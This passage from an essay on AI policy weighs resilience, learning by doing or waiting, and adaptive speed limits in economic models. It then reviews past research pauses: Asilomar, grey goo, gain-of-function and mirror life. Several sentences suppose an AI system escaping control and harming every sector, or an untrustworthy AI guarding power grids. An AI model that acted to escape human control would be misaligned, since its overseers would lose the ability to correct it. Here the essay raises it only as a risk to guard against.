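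"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change the economy gradually, mainly because better methods have little effect until companies turn them into products and people reorganise their work around them. Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These usage figures describe much weaker systems than today's, and the comparison with electricity assumes that people will still be the ones who have to adapt.

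Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this view that governments should try to reduce uncertainty and make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk. They argue that drastic restrictions meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Circuit breakers, which the essay mentions, are a good example of resilience. Regulators introduced them after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. They halt trading when prices move too fast, which limits the damage whether a person, a simple program or an advanced AI system causes the next crash.

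In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make their earlier argument depend less on slow progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. But they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society cannot rely on every developer to build a safe system or every government to restrict access. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central". They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to treating the preservation of existing institutions as a goal in itself.

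In the running example, suppose a resilience programme costs 1 in every future and reduces the loss in a catastrophe by a fifth. Under Proceed, it saves 200 in a catastrophe, so it is worthwhile if p is above 0.5 percent. Under Pace, it saves 60, so it is worthwhile if p is above about 1.7 percent. Both thresholds are below the assumed range of 2 to 30 percent, so people can support the programme without agreeing on p or on whether to slow down. Under Stop, the programme would be wasted unless someone else developed the technology.

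Even with the programme, a government still has to choose between the options. The programme makes faster development somewhat safer, which raises the probability above which Pace is better than Proceed from 5.2 to 6.3 percent. A government that invests in resilience may therefore reasonably allow slightly faster development, but only if the protection works.

Resilience usually means absorbing damage and recovering from it. Recovery from extinction is impossible, but resilience can still help prevent it by interrupting the events that lead there. Faster vaccine production, for example, might stop an engineered pandemic before it reached everyone. But defences designed for human attackers may fail against a system far more capable than people, which could look for weaknesses in all of them at once. Putting AI in charge of protecting power grids may help against criminals but could add to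 the danger if that AI cannot be trusted. Backups and manual controls that work without AI are useful in more futures.

If the programme does nothing in half of all catastrophes, its expected benefit is halved. Under Pace, it is worthwhile only if p is above about 3.3 percent, and that threshold is no longer below the whole range for p. A larger or cheaper programme might still pass the test, but it would not change the risk of the unrecoverable catastrophes. Reducing that risk requires preventing the dangerous system from being built or making it safe beforehand.

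## Waiting, learning and the speed of adoption

A society cannot recover from some catastrophes, so it would like to find out whether a technology could cause one before the technology spreads. It can learn by doing, which means using the technology more widely and observing the effects, or by waiting, which means keeping use at a fixed scale while researchers run tests and watch for slow effects. Wider use may do irreversible harm, and waiting postpones the benefits. Economists who have modelled this choice for AI disagree about whether the chance to learn is a reason to slow adoption down or speed it up, mainly because they assume different things about how people discover harms.

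### The value of information

Suppose the chance of catastrophe in the running example is 10 percent, which leaves 60 percent for the ordinary outcome and 30 percent for the great benefit. Without further information, the best option is Pace, with an expected value of 64.2. Now suppose researchers can find out in advance which column of the table is the true one. The society would then choose Stop if they found a catastrophe and Proceed if they found anything else. Before hearing the answer, it can expect

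0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 400 + 0.1 × 0 = 126.

The value of perfect information is 61.8, the difference between 126 and 64.2. Learning first is therefore worthwhile if the resources spent on research and the benefits lost during the delay total less than that. If each year of delay removes 5 percent of the value of whatever the society does next, the society could wait about 13 years for the answer and still do better than by deciding now.

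Real tests are imperfect, so the next table assumes a test that misses some catastrophes but never raises a false alarm. The last column gives the longest delay worth accepting, in whole years, at the same 5 percent a year.

| Catastrophes the test catches | Best option after a clean result | Value of the test | Longest delay |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | Pace | 15 | 4 years |
| 80% | Proceed | 41.8 | 9 years |
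| 100% | Proceed | 61.8 | 13 years |

The better tests are worth much more partly because a clean result from them is reassuring enough to justify full speed. Information has value only if it could change what the society does. A study that would move the estimate from 10 percent to either 8 or 12 is worth nothing here, however rigorous, because Pace is the best option at all three figures.

People who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much perfect information about it is worth. At a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, it is worth only 20, because the society would choose Proceed without it and be right 98 percent of the time. The value rises to about 83 at a 20.7 percent chance, where Pace and Stop are equally good, and falls to 46 at 30 percent. All these figures are well above zero, so people at both ends of the assumed range have some reason to support research into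 the danger.

### Option value and irreversibility

In the original table, Stop is worth 0 because the society never develops the technology. A temporary stop can be worth more. It is worth 126 minus the value lost to the delay if the society will learn the truth and can then start development. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value an action has because it leaves a later choice open.

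Adopting a technology can also leave a choice open. If people could switch it off without loss as soon as they learned it was dangerous, they would have no reason to wait, because they could enjoy its benefits while they learned.

Waiting has option value only if starting is hard to undo, information arrives in the meantime, and the society can act on that information. A government that forbids a technology for ten years and funds no research into its dangers gives up ten years of benefits and may know no more at the end than it did at the start.

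### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how fast a society should adopt a new technology when some adoption is irreversible. Their model economy has many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and if it does, the disaster arrives at a random time.

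After a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage each year. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. Some sectors can return to the old technology, but others cannot. Schools, for example, might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

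As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start with a 20 percent belief in a disaster, and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate of 5 percent a year. Their belief falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40. The society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. A sector should adopt when its potential damage is below a threshold L:

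L = a + (r − gN) × [(a − e^(−q)) / (m × λ × h) − e^(−q) / (r − gO)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is compared with the sector's yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of the new technology's quality.
- a is the sector's output per unit of the new technology's quality.
- r is the rate at which society discounts the future.
- gN and gO are the yearly growth rates of the new and old technologies' quality.
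- q is the natural logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's, so e^(−q) is the old quality as a fraction of the new.
- m is the current belief that there will be a disaster.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one.
- h is the chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that a = 1, r = 0.05, gO = 0.02, gN = 0.03, e^(−q) = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and h = 0.5, and that a sector's damage would be 1.2. The sector gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 a year by adopting the new technology.

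If a disaster traps the sector in the new technology, the sector loses the future output of the old one, which is worth 0.9 / (0.05 − 0.02) = 30. The new technology's damage also exceeds its output by 0.2 a year. This excess grows with the technology, so it adds 0.2 / (0.05 − 0.03) = 10 to the loss, for a total of 40.

When m is 20 percent, the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 percent. The expected loss is then 0.4 a year, four times the gain, so the sector should wait. When m falls to 5 percent, the chance is 0.25 percent and the expected loss is 0.1, which equals the gain. The threshold L has by then risen from 0.6 to 1.2, and the sector is about to adopt.

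### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Faster growth in the new technology does not always justify adopting it sooner, because the damage the sector might be stuck with grows faster too. If the technology grows at 4 percent a year instead of 3, the excess damage of 0.2 a year is worth 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 instead of 10, so the total loss is 50. At a belief of 5 percent, the expected loss is 0.125 a year, which is more than the gain of 0.1. The threshold is only 1.1, and the sector should keep waiting.

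At a belief of 20 percent, faster growth would raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. This makes no difference in the main version of the model, which assumes damage is at least as large as output in every sector. With a = 1, no sector adopts until L is above 1.

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a discount rate of 4 percent, growth of 2 percent for the old technology, and equal starting quality for the old and new technologies. People initially put the probability of a disaster at 20 percent. The disaster would arrive after 20 years on average, trap half of the sectors using the new technology, and cause yearly damage of one to five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

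Putting the example's numbers into the formula shows that the faster-growing technology should enter its first sectors earlier than the slower-growing one, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it soon becomes much better than the old technology. The slower-growing technology catches up after about 22 years, and by year 30 it should be in 29 percent of sectors, compared with 14 percent for the faster-growing one. Faster growth therefore delays the later stages of adoption, when the technology spreads to the sectors where it could do the most damage.

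The result also depends on how large the damage is and whether it grows. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) stated the result more simply in the abstract of a working paper with the same title, writing that faster growth means slower adoption if damage is proportional to productivity gains. In the 2024 abstract, they added that the damage must be large. They show in the published version that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner when a sector's damage is smaller than its output, although adoption should still be gradual.

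The published version also adds "typically" to the earlier abstract's claim that the best path is convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. It reverses one condition for this acceleration, requiring the new technology's growth advantage to be below a certain limit, whereas the working paper required it to be above a limit. Because the published version's limit rises indefinitely, adoption still accelerates eventually.

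Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their *Online Appendix* that faster growth leads to faster adoption if damage stays constant as the technology improves. They argue that many of AI's dangers grow with its capabilities. This seems right for cyberattacks and loss of control, but is less obvious for some other harms. For example, a school that has stopped teaching children to write may not harm them more each time the software improves.

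The model works only if the technology's growth rate is below the discount rate, because otherwise the value of the future is infinite. With a discount rate of 4 percent, it therefore cannot represent growth of 10 percent a year, as in Jones's models, let alone an intelligence explosion. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero, because a short delay gives up little compared with an almost infinite future, while a disaster could permanently spoil that future.

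Private firms adopt too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the company would be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but a government would need detailed knowledge of the damage to set it. A uniform tax delays adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a simpler rule that forbids the technology in only the most dangerous sectors until a certain date.

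### When harms appear only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning". His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) uses a two-period model to examine what happens if people discover harms only through use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so discovery is certain at full adoption.

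Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. At a 30 percent chance of harm, full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in the first period, so a society that could learn nothing would refuse the technology. A society that can learn from adoption whether the technology is harmful, and abandon it if so, has a 70 percent chance of finding it safe and gaining the benefit again. This adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, for a total of 0.43, so that society should accept the expected loss in the first period in order to learn.

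The next table shows how much of the economy should adopt the technology in the first period. The figures come directly from the model's payoffs, because the January 2024 manuscript has a sign error in its solution for the reversible case.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
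| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When people can reverse adoption, learning by doing favours full adoption in all three rows. When they cannot, its effect depends on how likely they think harm is. At a 20 percent chance of harm, an optimistic society should keep the technology out of part of the economy to limit the lasting damage if it proves harmful. At 27 percent, a mildly pessimistic society that would otherwise refuse the technology should adopt some of it as an experiment. At 30 percent, the risk is too high even for an experiment.

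*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from the journal *Economic Policy*, puts the conclusion more strongly, saying that when people can assess harms only in the real world, "the precautionary argument is turned on its head". This holds in the reversible case. In the irreversible case, an optimistic society still has a reason for caution, even though it can learn only by using the technology.

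Which kind of learning works better depends on the type of harm. Gans notes that testing before release is common for drugs, medical treatments and buildings, which behave much the same in the test as they do afterwards. Testing works less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once millions use it. In schools, a trial may show that AI discourages students but miss the new ways of learning that develop later, and so delay a useful tool.

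Gans also recommends keeping several designs of AI in development, because regulators who discover a harm can do little if no other design is ready. Collingridge gave similar advice. Nuclear power is a warning, since military requirements shaped the early choice of reactors more than safety or efficiency did.

A limited trial can combine the two kinds of learning. In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's unintended consequences may be hard to reverse, but proposes more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) use a model to reach a similar policy. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a test in a controlled setting, then uses the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Taxes alone cannot achieve the best outcome in this model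 because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they expect.

A small trial gives useful warning of a harm only if the harm appears at small scale, and some harms do not. For example, a single trading program may behave perfectly in a trial, but thousands of copies reacting to one another may cause a market crash.

### A firm that knows more than its regulator

The models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans describe what a well-meaning planner should do when everyone has the same information. In practice, the company developing a technology usually learns about its dangers first and may have reasons not to tell the regulator. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who does not know what the company will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. They look for the policy that does best in the worst case.

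Under the best policy, the company pays a fixed fee to take part, pays no further tax as its research advances, and must stop at a fixed limit, however optimistic it has become. Below the limit, the company can respond freely to what it discovers because it faces no further taxes. If the evidence alarms the company enough for it to stop, society would want it to stop too, because the company is always more willing than society to take risks.

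The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose that the next step in a technology brings a gain of 1 if it is safe. If it is harmful, society loses 9, but the company bears only 3 of that loss. The company will go ahead if it thinks the chance of harm is below 25 percent, but going ahead is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 10 percent. If nothing goes wrong for several years, the company's estimate might reasonably fall from 24 to 15 percent. The company should still stop, because 15 percent is above society's threshold.

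Dangers that appear as rare, extreme events produce this pattern, because each year without a pandemic or a market crash is mildly reassuring. A constant tax on each step does not solve the problem, because in the worst case the company's optimism grows just fast enough to make the next step worth the tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a firm limit, the expected loss to society can become arbitrarily large as the possible scale of the technology increases, even if both the company and society dislike risk.

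This policy resembles the "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies try out new products under relaxed rules. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up some form of sandbox for financial technology. The limit should stay where it is if the regulator learns nothing as the technology develops, and otherwise rise with good news and fall with bad.

### An adaptive speed limit

In the main model of the 2024 paper, the company learns only by doing, as its research advances. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting. At any moment, the technology has a scale, such as the amount of computing power used to train AI systems or the number of people who use them. Information can arrive when the scale increases, when time passes, or only through a combination of the two. For example, a side effect might appear only in people who have used a product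 for ten years, so neither a brief mass release nor ten years of laboratory work would reveal it.

The scale can grow or stay the same but never shrink, which makes slow growth valuable. A company that increases the scale today learns something, but it cannot undo the increase if bad news arrives next year. If it holds back, it keeps the option of staying small but benefits less if the technology proves safe.

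The regulator sets an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on the technology's scale in each period. The company can choose any scale up to the cap without paying a tax, but it cannot exceed the cap. The regulator sets each cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. Suppose the cap is 20 in the first year and will rise to 50 in the second, unless the regulator's tests find a danger, in which case it stays at 20. If the company finds a danger at a scale of 12, it can stop there.

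Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy, including any system of taxes, has a better worst-case guarantee across everything the company might learn and every attitude to risk the model allows.

1. The company might know no more than the regulator. No policy can then do better for society than the path the regulator would choose itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that path is worth.
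2. Under the speed limit, society never gets less than this. If the company grows as fast as the cap allows, it follows the regulator's own path. If it goes slower, it has a private reason for caution. Because the company takes risks more readily than society, a reason that is good enough for the company is good enough for society too.

The speed limit is also time-consistent, so the regulator never has a reason to replace the rest of the policy halfway through. This matters because companies ignore promises and threats that they expect a regulator to abandon. Suppose another policy sets the same caps but refunds part of an entry fee to companies that reach them. Once a company has paid the fee, the regulator would prefer to cancel the refund, because it rewards the company for expanding even when its own tests are worrying. A company that foresees this will not count on the refund. When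 the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both is time-consistent and has the best guarantee.

The cap changes as information arrives, but it is time-consistent because the regulator continues to want the rule that changes it. The proof assumes a regulator who cares only about society's welfare, so a new government with different aims, or one under pressure from the industry, could still abandon the rule.

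Slower growth can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave this out of their main model to isolate the effect of learning, but they show how to include it. In the extended model, a harmful technology can become safe over time, for example through safety research or new laws, and this happens more slowly at larger scales. The adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, with caps adjusted for the extra benefit of waiting.

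With hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo find a 2023 open letter calling for an AI pause premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. This is a fair point about learning by doing. But people would also see years without a disaster before a rare one, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's own account of weak optimism.

### If the first disaster is final

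All these models assume that someone is left to use the information. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society observes the disaster, returns to the old technology wherever it can, and carries on. In Gans's model, people discover the harm in the first period and make a better choice in the second. If the first disaster ends human life or permanently removes people's control, learning that the technology was dangerous is worth nothing, because nobody can make a second choice.

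Gradual adoption may also fail to limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster harms only the sectors that have adopted the technology, so adopting in a tenth of the sectors exposes only a tenth of them. But a single AI system that escaped control could harm people in every sector, including those that had never used it. If even limited use carries the full risk, adopting slowly gives up benefits without making anyone safer, and the choice is between no use and full use. Gradual adoption still helps if the danger increases with scale, or if a slow start gives people time to notice smaller failures.

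In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a catastrophe are reassuring even if nobody uses the technology. But if only use can cause the catastrophe, only years of use provide evidence about whether the technology is safe, and gathering that evidence means risking the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is deadly and that, if it is, using it brings catastrophe at a rate of 5 percent a year. After ten years of use without a catastrophe, the survivors can lower their estimate that it is deadly to about 6 percent. To learn this, they have taken a risk of nearly 4 percent that nobody would survive.

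Warning signs short of catastrophe are therefore the most valuable thing to learn from use. Suppose that the society in the running example starts with Pace at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If it gets a warning in time, it stops, and ends up 10 units worse off than if it had never started. With no chance of a warning, this plan is worth 64.2, exactly as much as Pace without learning. If four in five catastrophes would give a warning in time, it is worth

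94.2 − 0.08 × 10 − 0.02 × 300 = 87.4.

A laboratory test that caught the same share of catastrophes before anyone started would be worth more. Testing first had an expected value of 106 before subtracting the loss from delay, partly because a clean result allows full speed. But if the test caught only one catastrophe in five, testing first would be worth 70.2, and starting slowly while watching for warnings would be better. Whether to wait or start therefore depends on where warnings are likely to appear. For AI, some may appear in laboratory tests and others only when many systems work together.

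A speed limit does not rule out an irreversible disaster either. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee concerns society's *expected* welfare under the worst-case assumptions about what the company knows and wants. It allows some risk of catastrophe whenever the expected benefits are large enough. Someone who wants to exclude extinction, even if that means giving up almost any benefit, has to build that priority into the payoffs, which will make the cap much lower.

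### If the regulator learns little

An adaptive speed limit can rise only when the regulator has learned something. If the regulator's information never changes, the scale that looks best on the first day will always look best, so the cap stays constant. A cautious regulator then permanently caps a technology that may be safe, while an optimistic one may set the cap too high to ever restrain the company.

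The guarantee can also become very weak. It equals what the regulator could achieve alone, and a regulator who is ignorant and worried might choose not to start. In the running example, a regulator who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent and expects to learn nothing would choose Stop. The best guarantee is then 0, which is no better than a ban.

Deep uncertainty makes this harder. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's models, the regulator does not know what the company will discover, but the two start with the same estimate of the danger, and the regulator knows how its own information is likely to arrive. The theorem gives no rule for setting the cap when one group of experts initially estimates the danger at 2 percent and another at 30 percent. Evidence could eventually bring the groups together, but until it does, the choice of a starting estimate largely determines how fast the technology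 is allowed to grow.

The company's private knowledge helps society only if the company slows down in response. A company that finds a moderate danger, serious enough for society to want a halt but not serious enough to worry the company, will keep going until it reaches the cap. The regulator can prevent this only by finding out about the danger too, so Koh and Sanguanmoo stress the need for regulatory expertise. In practice, that means staff who can test the systems themselves, access to the company's own test results, and a duty to report failures that nearly caused serious harm.

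The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's scale and stop a company from exceeding the cap. The 2026 paper assumes the cap can't be broken and considers one company at a time. It leaves open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them. If several companies or countries are competing, capping one may shift the work to another whose tests the regulator never sees.

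## What past pauses show

A limit on the pace of development helps only if someone can enforce it. Scientists and governments have sometimes gone further and tried to stop a line of research while they found out more. Four calls for such a pause between 1974 and 2026 give some evidence of who complies, what people give up by pausing, and what they learn from it.

The outcome alone is weak evidence of whether a pause was right. If only the research itself could cause a disaster, the absence of one during a pause is no evidence either way. Years of research after a pause are better evidence, but only the recombinant DNA pause has been followed by many of them.

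### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's team at Stanford had joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to other DNA, and colleagues worried about what would happen if such DNA got into human gut bacteria. *A Controversy On Tape* lists questions nobody could answer at the time: whether altered organisms might endanger public health, whether it was ethical to move genes between species, and whether the technique would lead to genetically engineering people.

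In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one was giving bacteria a type of resistance gene that their species did not already have. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The letter asked only for caution with other animal DNA. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed a practical method of cloning genes and were among the people best able to do the experiments.

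As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the letter, although the signatories had no legal power to enforce it. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and a scientist who ignored the letter would have had to publish the results where the signatories would see them.

The letter called for an international meeting, which gave the pause a likely end date, but it set no scientific test for resuming. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments and to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. It began to relax them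 within three years, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

The pause delayed a small set of experiments by seven months, and the guidelines then made work slower and more expensive for several years. No company was yet selling a product made with the technique, but Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

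Scientists learned little about the actual hazards in those seven months, since nobody could do the experiments in question, but they did develop a way to sort experiments by danger. Later, under the guidelines, tests suggested that the standard laboratory strain of gut bacterium survived poorly in people, and when NIH researchers fed mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, the mice did not become infected. Decades of gene cloning have since given strong evidence that ordinary experiments of this kind are safe. Nobody had that evidence in 1974, and it doesn't show what the riskiest experiments would have done without precautions.

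The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the guidelines were relaxed partly because of scientific competition and industrial interest, not only because of new evidence. Both explanations can be true, since the tests were real and the people interpreting them had reasons to hope for reassuring results.

### What Asilomar left out

Historians have criticised the organisers of the Asilomar conference for defining the danger too narrowly and for their choice of participants. The organisers set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, which left laboratory safety, the subject the participants knew best. Many people still remember the conference as the time scientists noticed a danger and dealt with it themselves.

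*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* describes the threat of biological weapons as one of the most significant and least studied aspects of the meeting. It connects the meeting's omission of the subject with the absence of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against such weapons. The omission mattered because in the same decade the Soviet Union was secretly building a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, which a voluntary agreement about accidents could not stop.

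The participants were all scientists apart from a few lawyers and some journalists, and even the scientists were divided. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Joshua Lederberg opposed both the pause and adopting any declaration. *The Curious Incident* suggests that the immunologist Niels Jerne, who apparently missed the meeting because he was ill, might have strengthened their side enough to undermine the agreement. The consensus may therefore have depended on who attended.

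Before Asilomar, the American debate had centred on how far people should go in altering human nature. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how the debate turned to regulation and the accidental release of dangerous microbes between about 1975 and 1977. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade, a citizen from Wisconsin, wrote to Berg to ask about the subjects it would leave out. He pointed out that scientists themselves had urged the public to discuss the "moral, ethical, legal and political implications of genetic engineering".

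Members of the public got a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted some recombinant DNA research in 1976 until a panel of residents had studied it. The panel allowed the work to go ahead with a few extra precautions. It reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, but it was accountable to the people who lived next to the laboratories.

The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since trying to settle the ethics of human engineering in four days would very likely have failed. But the postponed question came back. In 2015, an international summit declared it irresponsible to use gene editing to create babies until safety and public consensus were much better established. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

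### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines small enough to build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. Machines that could feed on living matter might consume everything alive, a scenario people called "grey goo".

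Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the scenario to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics shared a danger that nuclear weapons lacked, because their products might replicate and a small group with knowledge but no rare materials might make them. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

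Nobody relinquished nanotechnology as Joy had proposed, and it is hard to say what they could have given up. No laboratory was close to building a self-replicating nanomachine, so a ban would have had to cover the ordinary chemistry and materials science that might one day lead to one. Governments were funding that science heavily. In 2003, the US Congress authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Joy also gave no test for when the work could safely resume.

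In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report of July 2004 found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry. It recommended attention to manufactured nanoparticles, which already existed and might be toxic when inhaled. Regulators could measure these particles and regulate the companies that made them.

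The scenario was also losing support among the people expected to build such machines. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that no machine could pick up and place individual atoms in the way Drexler described. Drexler disagreed, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that nanotechnological factories would not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves. If they were right, nobody developing useful nanotechnology would build grey goo by accident.

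None of this proved grey goo impossible. A US National Research Council panel concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would eventually achieve. A better reason for policymakers to drop the subject was that there was no project to stop, which is close to the test Nordmann suggested. But the institutions that dismissed the scenario also wanted nanotechnology to go ahead, so their lack of interest was weaker evidence than the lack of a mechanism.

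In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) thought the debate had wrongly focused on self-replicating machinery, which they accepted engineers might never build. In their view, engineers were increasingly using living materials, which already organise and copy themselves, and might deliberately start processes they could not control.

### Gain-of-function research

In late 2011, an American advisory board reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The researchers behind the papers had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. Work that makes a microbe more harmful or transmissible became known as gain-of-function research, although biologists also use the term for many harmless changes.

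*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how 39 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to a 60-day pause in research on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year, and the researchers ended it themselves.

The government's own pause came after a series of accidents in 2014 that did not involve enhanced viruses. Federal laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. In October, the White House stopped funding research likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air. One group of scientists wanted such research curtailed until somebody had measured its risks and benefits. Another replied that the research was safe and essential, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to measure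 that way.

The pause cut off funding for 21 studies, according to Discover. Agencies could exempt urgent work, and TheBlaze (2017) reported that ten projects received exceptions, five on flu and five on MERS. Nearly half of the halted work therefore restarted early, but nobody knows what the rest would have found.

The pause was to last until a broad deliberative process led to a new policy. This condition was clear, but a government could meet it without showing that the research was safe. The health department adopted a framework in December 2017, after 38 months, two international symposia, a contractor's risk-benefit analysis and a report by the advisory board. Epstein points out that the pause stayed in force for other departments because none adopted its own rules.

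The process produced a better definition. Earlier rules had listed particular viruses, whereas the board recommended reviewing any experiment likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, whatever the starting microbe. The disagreement continued, however, and former board members recall in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) that informed people on the two sides often could not agree because weighing risks against benefits involves values as well as facts.

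Reviewers considered only four proposals under the new framework in seven years. They approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed.

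The Covid-19 pandemic made the dispute over how to define gain-of-function research notorious. In 2021, a senator and a senior NIH official argued at a hearing about whether NIH had funded such research in Wuhan. The senator used the term for any work that increased a virus's dangerous properties, while the official used it for work that required special review. Epstein finds no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory, so the pandemic cannot be used to determine whether the pause ended too soon.

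American policy has since changed repeatedly. A 2024 policy widened the range of research under review but dropped the principle that Epstein considers most important, which he calls "No Blue Sky". It says that laboratories should not create a pathogen that would be unlikely to cause a pandemic unless somebody made it. An executive order of May 2025 then cut off federal funds for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and promised a replacement policy within months. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines passed without one, and *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (2026) describes how both researchers and NIH officials struggled to apply the order's criteria consistently.

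The replacement came in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bars federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven dangerous outcomes and could seriously harm society. An independent body reviews borderline proposals, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. The policy sets no condition for lifting the ban, but the White House must review it at least every four years. According to a footnote, stopping privately funded work would require a new law. Some infectious disease experts told Infection Control Today that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

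### Mirror life

All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the mirror-image forms. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life because every molecule would have to flip at once. A mirror bacterium would therefore also fail the "No Blue Sky" test.

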